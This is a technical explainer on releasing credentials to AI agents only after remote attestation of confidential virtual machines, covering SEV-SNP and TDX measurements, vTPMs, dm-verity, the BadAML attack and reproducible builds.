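# Attestation before key release: starting AI agents from measured images in confidential virtual machines

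## What the method protects, and the argument it rests on

In attestation before key release, the holder of a secret sends it to a remote computer only after that computer has presented a statement, signed by its own processor, identifying the software it started from. The method also applies beyond AI. *RFC 9334*, a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, includes the example of a healthcare system that refuses to send patient records to a machine not known to be in a good state. In another of its examples, a manufacturer releases the key to a machine-learning model only after the customer's device has passed the check.

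AI agents give the method a new use. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. That software, the agent runtime, consists of the control loop that calls the model repeatedly, the prompts, the connectors to outside tools, the memory, and the system beneath all of these. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that agents hold service credentials and build up sensitive context over many sessions, in pipelines that no single party fully controls. The hardware protections that the method needs are called confidential computing, and they are in use outside the laboratory but not yet routine. The survey cites a 2025 poll of more than 600 IT leaders by the market researcher IDC, in which 18% of organisations had these protections in production and 57% were piloting or testing them.

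A firm might run an agent that pays its suppliers on a machine rented from a cloud operator. The agent reads emailed invoices, compares them with the firm's purchase orders, and tells a payment service to transfer the money. The payment service accepts instructions from anyone who presents the firm's payment credential, a short string of characters, so anyone who copies the string can spend the firm's money. The agent cannot work without the credential, so the firm has to put it on a machine that the cloud operator owns.

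### Where the credential leaks

If a credential is stored in the image, the file or set of files from which the machine starts, every copy of the image contains the credential too, and people copy, cache and share images. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023) covers 337,171 images from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged programs called containers, and from 8,076 private registries. Of these images, 8.5% contained secrets, including 18 for the payment company Stripe.

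Pagani and Ivanov (2026), in *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, scanned more than 90,000 Docker Hub accounts for the security firm Binarly. They collected 98,816 strings that looked like secrets and confirmed that at least 199 were valid credentials, though they could test only some types. Of the 199, 81 opened accounts at AI services and four were live Stripe tokens. They also recovered secrets that developers had deleted, because a container image consists of layers and a deletion in a later layer leaves the earlier one intact. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Publicly shared AMI*, secrets often end up in Amazon's virtual machine images too, and a single command makes such an image public.

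Storing the credential in a settings file beside the image is little safer. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), a vendor's own study, counts 24,008 unique secrets exposed in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, the common way of connecting agents to tools. Encrypting the image leaves the same problem, because the machine then needs the key to decrypt it.

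The alternative is to keep the secret out of the image and have a service supply the credential on request. Security then depends on how the service determines which requests to grant. Amazon's platform for hosting agents uses location. A metadata service supplies temporary credentials to the virtual machine in which the agent runs, and AWS's *security credentials management* page warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials". AWS adds that where several agents share one machine, each can read the credentials of all the others. Short lifetimes and narrow permissions limit the damage, but they do not help with the case that matters here, in which a host administrator starts an edited copy of the invoice agent where the original should run. The edited copy gets the credential because its request comes from the right location.

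### Who supplies the parts

No single party builds the invoice agent. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, distinguish five contributors, whose parts in the example are these:

| Party | What it supplies | What can go wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | The physical machine, the software that runs virtual machines, storage, network | A compromised or dishonest host reads memory or swaps the image |
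| Model provider | The language model, as weights or as a network service | Flaws or vulnerabilities in the model |
| Agent developer | Control loop, prompts, fine-tuned additions to the model | Errors or a backdoor in the runtime |
| Tool provider | The payment service, the mailbox, the purchase-order database | Unreliable or compromised services |
| User | The firm's instructions and confidential records | Sensitive data passes through everyone else's components |

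The invoices themselves come from outside this list: suppliers write them, or people who pretend to be suppliers.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes model owners who fear that the infrastructure provider will copy their weights, infrastructure providers who fear that a customer's workload will attack the host, and data owners who fear both of the others. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns the keys to a separate key-release authority, which by default has no administrative access to the host. This separation also matters for the invoice agent, because a cloud operator that administered both the machine and the key broker (the service that holds secrets and releases them) could release the credential to itself.

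### Hashes, signatures and confidential virtual machines

An agent's own report cannot prove that its software is unmodified, because a modified agent could produce the same report. The proof has to come from a layer below the software, and it uses two cryptographic tools.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-384, which AMD's processors use, produces a hash of 384 bits, or 48 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the first. Two parties can therefore check whether they hold the same image of many gigabytes by comparing 48 bytes. A measurement is a hash of software or configuration that a machine records before the software runs.

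A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner publishes. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The check does not show that the message is true. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party. It lets a checker who knows only AMD's own public key recognise signatures from individual AMD chips. Anyone can also use a public key to encrypt a message that only the matching private key can decrypt.

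A virtual machine is a computer that software creates within a physical one, so that an operator can rent one server to many customers. The hypervisor is the program that creates virtual machines and divides the processor and memory among them. The physical machine and its hypervisor are called the host, and the virtual machine and everything running in it are called the guest. The hypervisor can ordinarily read and write all of the guest's memory, so an administrator of the host can copy the payment credential once it is there.

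In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, so the hypervisor cannot read it. This is a type of trusted execution environment, in which hardware shields part of the processor's work from other software on the machine. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX.

### Whom a confidential virtual machine distrusts

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) sets out the threat model, which lists who may be hostile and what they can do. The hypervisor is treated as an adversary with full privileges. It may read and write host memory, choose which physical memory backs the guest, inject interrupts, pause, copy and move the guest, and control every device the guest talks to. Against these attacks, the hardware offers confidentiality, detection of memory tampering, and signed proof of what the guest started from. The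 host's operating system, employees with administrator rights, other tenants, the network and storage are also untrusted. Data that leaves the guest's memory needs ordinary software encryption.

The method still requires trust in the chip maker, whoever has physical custody of the running machine, and the guest's own code. The chip maker's factory, handling of root keys and security processor firmware must all be sound. Someone with physical access to the machine can defeat the protection with a probe on the memory bus. Bugs in the guest's code also remain exploitable.

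The same company usually keeps the machine and operates the hypervisor, so the customer trusts it with the hardware but not with the software. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) makes the same distinction, trusting the provider not to tamper with hardware and trusting none of its software. This is odd but defensible, because an attack by a dishonest administrator with a remote login takes far fewer resources than one that requires laboratory equipment and access to a live server. However, a genuine chip is not enough, since an attacker could have physical possession of it. *Proof of Cloud* therefore aims to assure the customer that the machine is in a trusted facility.

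Two gaps in this protection matter for the invoice agent. SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, so the operator can switch the agent off and leave the suppliers unpaid. A confidential virtual machine by itself also protects only the main processor's memory. Bodea and colleagues note that if the language model runs on a graphics processor, that processor's memory stays exposed to the hypervisor unless the graphics processor has its own confidential-computing features.

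### The roles in RFC 9334

In remote attestation, a remote party obtains a machine's signed statement about itself and evaluates it. *RFC 9334* defines the vocabulary, roles and messages for this procedure but does not specify protocols. The IETF published it as an informational document, which ranks below an internet standard.

The attester is the machine being checked, here the guest with the invoice agent. It produces signed evidence, consisting of measurements and facts about the platform. The verifier appraises this evidence using input from two other parties. An endorser, typically the manufacturer (AMD in the example), vouches that the attester's hardware can measure and sign reliably. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that count as acceptable, and for the invoice agent that would be whoever builds the image. The verifier then sends its finding to the relying party,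 here the key broker, which decides whether to release the payment credential.

There are two further roles: the verifier's owner writes the policy that the verifier applies, and the relying party's owner writes the policy that the relying party applies. One organisation may fill several roles, and the firm might well run both the verifier and the key broker. The relying party treats the attester as non-compliant until an acceptable result arrives.

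### Five premises

The case for releasing the payment credential is an argument, and it has five premises.

1. The evidence comes from genuine hardware. Any program can print the hash of an approved image, so the statement counts for something only if a key inside a real processor signed it. On SEV-SNP that key derives from fuses that AMD sets during manufacture. Asad and colleagues report that researchers extracted the root secret from first-generation chips and could forge evidence for them, so the premise has already failed at least once.

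2. The measurements cover what determines behaviour at the start. Suppose the invoice agent fetches its prompt from a web server after starting. The hash of the image is then the same whether the prompt tells the agent to check each invoice against an order or to pay everything under 10,000 euros. Bodea and colleagues object that confidential virtual machines attest one monolithic image, and not the set of model, additions, prompts and tools that together govern an agent.

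3. The approved measurements stand for software that deserves the key. A backdoored image has a hash like any other, and the processor will report it faithfully. In the phrase of Asad and colleagues, the measurement is "identity, not behavior". Somebody must have had good grounds for putting that hash on the verifier's list.

4. The key reaches the machine that gave the evidence. Otherwise a hostile host could present a sound machine's evidence and collect the credential on another. The storage system in *CVM-Store* (2026) meets the difficulty by making a fresh key pair at each start. The guest puts its public key into the signed evidence, along with a nonce, a random number that shows the evidence is not an old copy. The user encrypts the secrets to that public key, and a machine that restarts or moves has to go through attestation again.

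5. That machine stays in the proven state. Birkholz and colleagues concede that the attester's state might change immediately after it has produced the evidence. Bodea and colleagues assume the premise outright: once a component has passed validation, they do not try to defend against its later compromise. An invoice agent may run for weeks on a proof from its first minute.

Forough and colleagues list four assumptions, which only partly overlap with the five premises. They too assume that the hardware is sound and that the measured code is the code the relying party means to trust. They also state two assumptions that the five premises take for granted, that the cryptography holds and that the verifier works correctly. The assumption about the verifier matters because NVIDIA lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats its design does not cover. Forough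 and colleagues do not separately assume that the machine stays as it was, which is probably the hardest assumption to defend for a long-running agent.

### Two conclusions

The weaker conclusion is that the key broker gives no key to a machine that started from an altered image. This requires genuine hardware, measurements that would register the alteration, and delivery to the right machine. The only part of premise 3 it needs is that the verifier's list contains the hash of the image the firm intended and no others. The quality of that image does not matter. Premise 5 is not needed either, because the conclusion concerns only the moment of release. The administrator with the edited copy of the invoice agent now fails, because the copy has a different hash and the broker does not release the key. Without it, the edited agent cannot pay anyone. The conclusion covers only what the broker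 does, so if the approved agent later writes the credential into a log, any machine that reads the log has it.

The stronger conclusion is that whatever holds the key behaves well. The five premises together establish this only if "deserves" is read very strictly, to mean that the approved software does the right thing with every invoice it could ever receive. Comparing hashes cannot establish that. Forough and colleagues note that a trusted execution environment will faithfully execute a flawed agent, and that attestation cannot show that an agent's goals are correct or benign. The language model chooses its actions based on text that outsiders write, so an unaltered agent on sound hardware may still pay a fraudulent invoice.

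Checking which software is running is easy to confuse with checking how it will behave, because the same terms are often used for both. NVIDIA writes that the key broker releases secrets only after the environment has proved its integrity. "Integrity" here means that the software is the expected software, though a reader may take it to describe conduct. The same page lists vulnerabilities in the application among the risks that remain.

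## How a virtual machine's starting state is measured

The administrator's edited copy of the invoice agent gets no credential because its hash differs from the approved one. This check requires something outside the agent to compute the hash before the agent runs, and the hash must cover the part that the administrator edited. The processor meets the first requirement. Whether the hash covers the edited part depends on how the virtual machine starts. On some cloud services, the processor's own hash covers little more than the firmware, the small program that runs before the operating system.

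### Measured boot and secure boot

A computer starts in stages. The firmware loads a boot loader, the boot loader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts everything else, including the agent runtime. In both secure boot and measured boot, each stage examines the next before handing over control, but the two methods use the result differently.

Under secure boot, the firmware holds a list of public keys and runs a boot loader only if its signature can be verified with one of them. Under measured boot, each stage hashes the next, records the hash where later software cannot erase it, and then runs the next stage regardless of the hash. A machine with only measured boot will therefore start a backdoored kernel, but the verifier will later find a hash that is not on its list, and the key broker will withhold the credential.

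Secure boot alone would do little to protect the invoice agent. A Linux distributor's key accepts every kernel the distributor has signed, including old ones with known security holes. The signature also does not cover the agent's code, so the administrator could run an edited control loop on a properly signed kernel. The key broker may not even be able to check whether secure boot was on. *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample* (Suzaki, 2026) compared four cloud services and found that evidence from the processor does not cover secure boot. Azure allowed the secure boot setting to be changed after the virtual machine was created, Google Cloud fixed it at creation, and Sakura, a Japanese provider, did not offer secure boot for confidential virtual machines.

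Updates are easier to handle with secure boot than with hash checks, because a new version always has a new hash but can be signed with the same key. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends secure boot for machines with graphics processors, where it allows only drivers that the Linux distribution has signed.

### The launch digest, page by page

On SEV-SNP machines, the AMD Secure Processor makes the first measurement. It is a small, separate processor on the same chip, with its own firmware, and the hypervisor cannot read its internal state. The hypervisor assembles the guest's initial memory from 4,096-byte pages and passes them to the secure processor before the guest runs.

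AMD's specification defines three commands for this. The start command sets the digest to zero. The update command adds memory, and for each page the secure processor hashes the contents, fills in a record of 112 bytes, hashes the record to get the new digest, and encrypts the page with the guest's key. The finish command closes the digest. The record has these fields:

| Field | Bytes | What it holds |
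|---|---|---|
| Current digest | 48 | The digest as it stood after the previous page |
| Contents | 48 | The SHA-384 hash of the page |
| Length | 2 | The length of the record |
| Page type | 1 | For example, ordinary data or processor state |
| Migration flag | 1 | Whether the page belongs to an image used for moving guests between machines |
| Permissions | 4 | What the guest's lower privilege levels may do with the page |
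| Guest address | 8 | Where the guest will find the page in its memory |

If ‖ stands for joining strings end to end, the rule for page n is:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest ‖ SHA-384(page n) ‖ length, type, flag, permissions and address of page n)

Suppose a guest consists of three pages, A, B and C, which belong at addresses 1, 2 and 3. Page B contains the start-up code that checks the disk. The table shows the approved launch and three launches that differ from it, and omits the fields that stay the same.

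| Launch | First record and its hash | Second record and its hash | Third record and its hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0, hash of A, address 1 → D1 | D1, hash of B, address 2 → D2 | D2, hash of C, address 3 → D3 |
| One byte of B changed | 0, hash of A, address 1 → D1 | D1, hash of altered B, address 2 → E2 | E2, hash of C, address 3 → E3 |
| B and C exchange addresses | 0, hash of A, address 1 → D1 | D1, hash of C, address 2 → F2 | F2, hash of B, address 3 → F3 |
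| Right addresses, but C loaded before B | 0, hash of A, address 1 → D1 | D1, hash of C, address 3 → G2 | G2, hash of B, address 2 → G3 |

If the administrator changes one byte of page B to disable the disk check, the digest after page A is still D1, but the record for B contains a different hash, so the next digest is E2 instead of D2. Page C is unchanged, but its record now begins with E2, so the final digest is E3 instead of D3. The administrator could try to restore D3 by replacing page C, but the new page's record would still begin with E2. It would therefore differ from the approved record but need the same SHA-384 hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct such a record.

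When B and C swap addresses, their contents stay the same, but the processor reads C's code where B's should be. Each record includes the page's address as well as its hash, so the second record differs from the approved one and the final digest is F3. A scheme that only added up the page hashes would give the same total as before the swap.

The digest identifies the sequence of steps used to build the guest, not only the final contents of its memory. If the hypervisor loads C before B but puts both at their proper addresses, the guest's memory is byte for byte what the firm approved, but the digest differs and the guest fails the check. Rejecting a sound guest is safer than accepting a bad one, but to avoid it, whoever computes the expected digest must know exactly how the host assembles guests. AMD removed one source of such false alarms by having the secure processor measure each 2-megabyte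 page as 512 consecutive small pages, so the hypervisor's choice of page size doesn't affect the digest.

### Pages whose contents stay out of the digest

AMD defines six types of page. The secure processor hashes the contents of two types, ordinary pages and pages that hold a virtual processor's starting register values, which determine where execution begins. For the other four, it sets the contents field to zero and records only the remaining fields.

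The contents of zero pages don't need to be hashed, because the secure processor writes the zeros itself. The secrets page holds random keys that the guest uses to communicate with the secure processor, and hashing them would give every launch a different digest. A third type, called "unmeasured", loads bytes supplied by the hypervisor into the guest's encrypted memory, so the guest's code must treat them as untrusted input.

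The fourth type is the CPUID page, in which the hypervisor describes the processor's features to the guest. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists this page among the items in the digest, but under AMD's specification the digest covers the page's address and type but not its contents. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, also describes the contents as unmeasured. The secure processor checks the contents against a security policy, though AMD exempts entries outside the standard and extended ranges. The kernel documentation adds that this check helps only if the guest takes its CPUID values from the page at every stage of the boot.

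According to Google Cloud, the digest also includes a separate register page for each virtual processor, in order. The same image therefore has different digests on machines with two and four virtual processors.

The digest covers more or less of the invoice agent's software depending on what the hypervisor loads before launch. In direct boot, the hypervisor supplies the kernel at launch, so the guest doesn't have to find it on a disk. According to Asad and colleagues, the digest then covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial ramdisk (a small temporary file system that the kernel uses to find the real disk), the kernel command line (a string of settings) and the initial processor state.

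On Google Cloud, the SEV-SNP launch digest covers the firmware and the initial processor state, but not the kernel. Two customers with the same firmware and number of virtual processors should therefore get the same digest, even if one runs the invoice agent and the other runs a program written to steal the agent's credential. A key broker that checked only this digest would release the credential to both.

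### The extend rule

By the time the firmware loads a boot loader, the launch digest is closed. The hashes of later stages go into measurement registers, which software cannot set to a value of its choice. It can only extend them, and Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* gives the rule:

new value = hash(old value ‖ hash of the measured data)

In Google Cloud's worked example, a register starts at zero and receives three events. The first is the firmware's version string, the second identifies the confidential-computing technology in use, and the third is four zero bytes that mark the end of the stage. On a machine with AMD's older SEV technology, the register's SHA-256 values after each event begin 0c3684a7, 509f590b and a0b5ff33. On a machine with SEV-SNP, only one byte of the events differs, a 4 instead of a 1 in the second event, and the final value begins 50597a27.

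Order matters here for the same reason as in the launch digest. The rule also prevents erasure, because to remove an entry, a program would have to find data whose hash returns the register to its earlier value. Only resetting the machine returns the register to zero, and the firmware then starts recording again.

The final register value alone does not show which event differed from the expected sequence, so the guest also keeps a log of the events. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the register value. The two will differ if the log has been edited.

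A register is reliable only if the software that writes to it records the correct hashes. If the administrator replaces the boot loader, the firmware hashes the replacement and extends a register with that hash before running it. The replacement can then load an altered kernel and extend the register with the approved kernel's hash, so that the later entries look normal. It cannot remove its own hash, however, so the change can still be detected if the firmware recorded that hash correctly.

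Firmware's measurement of itself cannot prove that its code is unaltered. Google's firmware, for example, records its version string in the register instead of a hash of its code, so altered firmware that supplied the same string would produce the same value. The launch digest would change, because the secure processor, rather than the firmware, hashes the firmware's code.

### Intel's registers

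Intel TDX stores both the launch measurement and later ones in hardware-protected registers. The launch register is called MRTD, for "measurement of the trust domain" ("trust domain" is Intel's name for a confidential virtual machine). As the hypervisor adds the initial pages, which typically contain the virtual firmware, the TDX module hashes them into MRTD. This module is an Intel component isolated from the hypervisor. The hypervisor then issues a command that finalises MRTD, after which nothing can extend it, as enclaive's *Attestation Report* explains.

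Four run-time measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start at zero and follow the extend rule with SHA-384. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *sysfs devices virtual misc tdx guest*, Linux presents MRTD and the RTMRs as files from version 6.16. The MRTD file is read-only, while writing to an RTMR file extends the register instead of replacing its value.

Suzaki gives a typical division of the boot chain:

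| Register | What it covers | What makes the entry |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware | TDX module |
| RTMR0 | TDX configuration and hardware tables from the host | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR1 | Kernel and boot parameters | Boot loader |
| RTMR2 | Kernel command line and initial ramdisk | Linux kernel |
| RTMR3 | Reserved | Nothing by default |

Separate registers make updates easier to handle, since a new kernel doesn't change the firmware's value in MRTD. The hardware protects all five values from the host, but it computes only MRTD independently. The RTMRs depend on the chain of software that starts with the measured firmware.

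The default measurements don't cover the agent runtime. Google Cloud lets customers extend RTMR3 with measurements of their own programs, and Phala's *Attestation Integration* describes a system that extends it with a hash of the application's configuration before its key service releases anything. In Suzaki's samples, RTMR3 was zero on both Google Cloud and Azure. The other three RTMRs were also zero on Azure, so the processor's evidence there identified the firmware but nothing that ran after it.

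### Where the vTPM runs

A SEV-SNP guest has a launch digest but no counterpart to Intel's run-time registers. If the digest covers only the firmware, the guest needs somewhere else to record measurements of the boot loader and kernel. Ordinary computers use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that keeps extendable platform configuration registers (PCRs) and signs statements about them. A virtual TPM (vTPM) does this in software, so anyone who can alter its memory can alter its registers.

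On Google Cloud, the provider's hypervisor manages the vTPM, and Google states that it controls both the vTPM and the virtual firmware. It classifies the SEV-SNP launch measurement as hardware-attested and the measurements of the boot loader, kernel and user programs as software-attested. Relying on this vTPM for the invoice agent means trusting the provider, which the confidential virtual machine was supposed to make unnecessary. A host administrator who controls the vTPM could start an edited kernel and put the approved kernel's values in the PCRs. The launch digest would still be correct, because the firmware had not changed.

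The vTPM can instead run inside the guest, where encryption protects its memory from the host. It also needs protection from the guest's own kernel, which could otherwise rewrite the record of how it started. SEV-SNP provides this through four privilege levels inside the guest, from VMPL0, the highest, to VMPL3. A small program called the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) runs at VMPL0 and hosts the vTPM. The operating system runs at a lower level, and the hardware prevents it from reading or writing the module's memory. The secure processor includes the module in its launch measurement, so the launch digest identifies the vTPM's code, and the verifier has grounds to trust the PCR values that record the kernel.

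Suzaki's comparison suggests that this arrangement is far from universal. On AWS and Google Cloud, the operating system ran at VMPL0, which leaves no higher level inside the guest for a vTPM. On Sakura, it ran at VMPL2. Azure's evidence gave level 0, but Suzaki doubts that value because Microsoft's description of its OpenHCL software puts the operating system at VMPL2 and the vTPM at VMPL0. Suzaki's conclusion that vTPMs on confidential virtual machines are not trustworthy is too general, since the same slides treat a vTPM at its own privilege level as covered by attestation.

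A vTPM inside the guest also has drawbacks. Asad and colleagues point out that each version of the SVSM gives a different launch digest, so the verifier must keep track of those versions as well. Stored keys can also disappear. When Suzaki created keys in each provider's vTPM and restarted the machines, the keys survived on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud but not on Sakura, whose vTPM starts afresh each time. Even when keys survive, the customer does not know how confidentially the provider stores them.

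Phala tries to strengthen Google's vTPM by including a hash of Intel's signed statement in the statement that the vTPM signs. According to Phala's documentation, this proves that both statements come from the same virtual machine. That is true only if the vTPM can be trusted, because a host that controlled it could make it sign the same hash.

### Covering a disk with one hash

The invoice agent's operating system and runtime occupy gigabytes of disk, far more than the initial pages. Hashing the whole disk at every start would be slow. It also would not protect against a hostile host, which controls the disk and could supply the approved contents during the check and different contents afterwards.

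A Linux feature called dm-verity solves both problems by checking each block of the disk when the guest reads it. Asad and colleagues cite it as one way to extend trust from the launch measurement to code that loads later. When the image is built, a tool divides the disk into blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. If each hash is 32 bytes, 128 fit in a block. An 8-gigabyte disk has 2,097,152 blocks, whose hashes fill 16,384 more blocks. The hashes of those blocks fill 128 blocks, and the hashes of those 128 fill one. The 32-byte hash of this last block is the root of the hash tree.

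The builder puts the root hash of a hash tree on the kernel command line. When the guest reads a block, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the block's entry in the tree. The kernel then checks the block that holds that entry in the same way, and continues up to the root. If any comparison fails, the read fails.

If the administrator edits the agent's control loop on the disk but leaves the hash tree alone, the edited block no longer matches its entry and the guest cannot read it. If the administrator also rebuilds the tree, the root changes, and the kernel accepts the disk only with the new root on its command line. In a direct boot on SEV-SNP, the command line is part of the launch digest, and on TDX it enters RTMR2, so the verifier receives an unfamiliar measurement on either platform.

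The measurement must also cover the kernel and the initial ramdisk, because they must turn on dm-verity and stop if verification fails. The disk must be read-only, since even a legitimate change would make it no longer match the hash tree. The invoice agent therefore keeps the records it needs to write, such as which invoices it has paid, on a separate disk. Encryption can hide that disk's contents from the host, but a measurement at start-up cannot cover records that do not exist yet.

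### What the measurements leave out

Even with direct boot and dm-verity, several things that affect the invoice agent stay outside the digest:

- File systems that the guest mounts later without a measured root hash. If the agent's connector to the payment service is on such a disk, the host can replace the connector and every measurement stays the same.
- Code that the guest downloads, for the same reason as a prompt that it fetches from a web server after starting. If the measured code contains the expected hash of the download and checks it, this gap closes.
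- Changes while the machine runs. The launch digest is closed by then, and a register changes only when software extends it.
- Some of the information that the host supplies during start-up. A virtual machine has to learn from the hypervisor how much memory and which devices it has, and part of this description may reach the guest outside the measured pages.

The firm can address disks and downloads when it builds the image. Information from the host is harder to address, because the guest needs it to start and the host is untrusted.

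### BadAML: a correct digest and a compromised guest

*BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025), which won a Distinguished Paper Award at the ACM CCS security conference, showed how much harm one such input can do. It concerns the Advanced Configuration and Power Interface (ACPI), a standard for telling an operating system about the machine's hardware. ACPI tables can contain small programs in a bytecode called AML. The operating system runs these programs in its kernel, where they can read and write memory.

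A virtual machine gets its ACPI tables from the hypervisor, whereas a physical computer gets them from its manufacturer, whom the owner has to trust anyway. Takekoshi and colleagues assume a malicious cloud host that supplies ACPI Machine Language (AML) code through an interface hypervisors ordinarily use to configure guests. The guest's kernel executes the AML, and memory encryption does not stop it because it runs inside the guest. The researchers used this route to run code of their choice in Linux and Windows guests without affecting attestation. They describe the attack as independent of the operating system and the processor.

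In the invoice example, every measurement would match. The processor is genuine, the image is the one the firm approved, and the key broker correctly releases the payment credential. The host's code inside the guest then reads the credential. The weaker conclusion about key release is still true, but it doesn't protect the credential, because the measurements did not cover something that determined how the guest behaved at the start.

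At least one confidential-computing product, Contrast, had to respond to the technique. According to a security advisory for Contrast, reproduced in Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution*, an attacker who controls the host could use the technique to run code in the guest, and Contrast's threat model assumes such an attacker.

Among the four remedies that Takekoshi and colleagues consider, turning ACPI off removes the route but gives up compatibility with existing systems. Closing the configuration interface prevents the provider from configuring guests flexibly. A third remedy is to measure the tables, and TDX firmware that follows Suzaki's division already records their hashes in RTMR0. These hashes help only if the verifier checks RTMR0 and knows which tables are harmless, and the researchers ask who would audit tables that an untrusted cloud supplies.

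Their preferred remedy is a sandbox that restricts which memory AML can access. A confidential guest leaves part of its memory unencrypted so that it can communicate with devices. The sandbox blocks AML from the encrypted part and lets it use the rest, which was all that legitimate AML needed in their tests. They tried it on 18 configurations of confidential virtual machines from AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle, covering both operating systems and both makes of processor. The sandbox stopped the attack without breaking normal functions. Each memory access by AML took 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but such accesses are few and occur mostly during boot.

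This seems the best of the four for the invoice agent, because nobody has to judge the host's tables. Privasys' *ACPI* (2026), a patch proposed for the Linux kernel, applies the same restriction to SEV-SNP and TDX guests. The restriction is part of the guest's kernel, so when the measurements cover the kernel, the firm can limit its approval to kernels that include the restriction.

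## From a signed image to an approved measurement

A firm that wants only kernels with the AML restriction to receive its payment credential has to give the verifier the measurements of such kernels and leave out all others. The measurements on the verifier's list are its reference values. Three different claims can lie behind an entry on that list, and they are easy to confuse:

- This image has hash H.
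- This publisher signed H.
- H is fit to receive this key.

An image's hash can be correct even if no publisher has signed it. For example, if the host administrator starts an edited copy of the invoice agent, the processor measures the copy correctly, but the developer never signed that measurement.

A publisher's signature can also be valid on an image that should not get the key. Suppose researchers found that a malicious PDF invoice could take over the program that reads it in version 6 of the invoice agent, and the developer fixed the flaw in version 7. Version 6 still has the same hash and a valid signature, because discovering the flaw did not change the image. A host administrator who kept a copy of version 6 can start it, email it a malicious invoice and take the credential from inside. Running an old signed version to exploit its flaws is called a rollback attack.

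A new version with a back door is just as unfit, and it may also have a valid signature, because an intruder on the developer's build machine could add the back door before the signing step. Asad and colleagues add that with closed-source code, attestation proves which binary is running but not that it does what its vendor claims.

Whether to approve an image also depends on which key it will receive. A test build that logs every request in full may be properly signed and harmless with a test credential, but it should never receive the live one. A person has to decide which keys an image may receive, because neither the processor nor the signature can determine that.

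### From source code to the verifier's list

Version 7 of the invoice agent passes through five steps before the key broker will release a credential to it.

The developer's build system compiles the source code and libraries into a disk image, a kernel and an initial ramdisk. It puts the disk's dm-verity root hash on the kernel command line, so the launch digest also covers the agent's code when the virtual machine uses direct boot.

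**Signature.** The build system signs the hash of the finished image. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) suggests using Cosign, a tool from the open-source signing project Sigstore, or an equivalent. The framework, a public review draft by the American research organisation MITRE and two companies, places the signing key in a key-management service or a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without revealing the key. The signature covers the image file, but the processor will report a different hash, the launch digest, so someone still has to connect the two.

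**Bill of materials.** A software bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the components in an image and their versions. Spina and colleagues require a signed one and two checks against it. Every listed component must be present in the listed version, and nothing unlisted may load. The second check uses a log from the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a Linux feature that hashes programs and libraries as they load. The framework makes it optional to compare the components with a database of known vulnerabilities. Only that comparison could flag the PDF flaw in version 6, and only if the flaw was in a listed library and somebody had reported it. A back door in the developer's own code would not appear in such a database.

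VirTEE's open-source tool *sev-snp-measure* repeats the processor's digest computation on an ordinary computer. For a direct boot, its inputs include the measured files, the command line, and the number and type of virtual processors. In one example from its documentation, a guest with one virtual processor of type "EPYC-v4" has a digest that begins 1c8bf2f3.

Some of these inputs are not part of the image. With QEMU, a common program for running virtual machines, the type of virtual processor appears in a starting register, which changes the digest. The starting state also records which protection features are on, and the tool's documentation gives a new default value for them after Linux 6.6. If the firm runs the agent on two processor types, with either two or four virtual processors, it needs four digests for one image.

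Calculating the digest in advance prevents the host from influencing which image is approved. Starting the image once on the rented machine and copying the digest from its evidence would be easier, but it would approve whatever the host had loaded, including an edited copy.

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, tests this idea on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. CENSUS bundled the kernel, ramdisk and command line of Ubuntu 24.04 into one file and started it. The measurement in RTMR1 matched the expected value exactly. CENSUS also reproduced MRTD with a Google tool, though part of the firmware's source was opaque, and did not try to precompute RTMR0. It concludes that customers can reliably calculate measurements beforehand. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the procedure took expected values from the vTPM's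 event log, which the machine writes as it starts.

**Registration.** Somebody then adds the digests to the verifier's list. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider builds and signs the workload image and sets the policy for releasing its key, while the supplier of the confidential-computing software and the platform operator register the reference values. If the platform operator is also the cloud operator, it could register the hash of an edited image, so the firm with the invoice agent should not use this arrangement in that case.

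Such lists have no settled format. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024) proposed one for SEV-SNP based on CoRIM, an IETF format for reference values, but that version of the draft expired in February 2025. Spina and colleagues use YAML, a general-purpose text format, and plan to move to CoRIM.

### Why the build must be reproducible

People review source code, but the processor measures the finished binary. An outsider who has read the source of version 7 cannot tell whether a digest on the verifier's list came from that source. The outsider can rebuild the image from the source and compare digests, but this works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and instructions always produce the same bytes. Otherwise the digests may differ even if nobody has tampered with the image.

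Asad and colleagues name three things that break reproducibility: a compiler whose output varies, a dependency without a fixed version, and a timestamp inside a binary. Disk images can also differ between builds because the tools that create file systems and dm-verity trees insert random values unless the builder sets them to fixed values.

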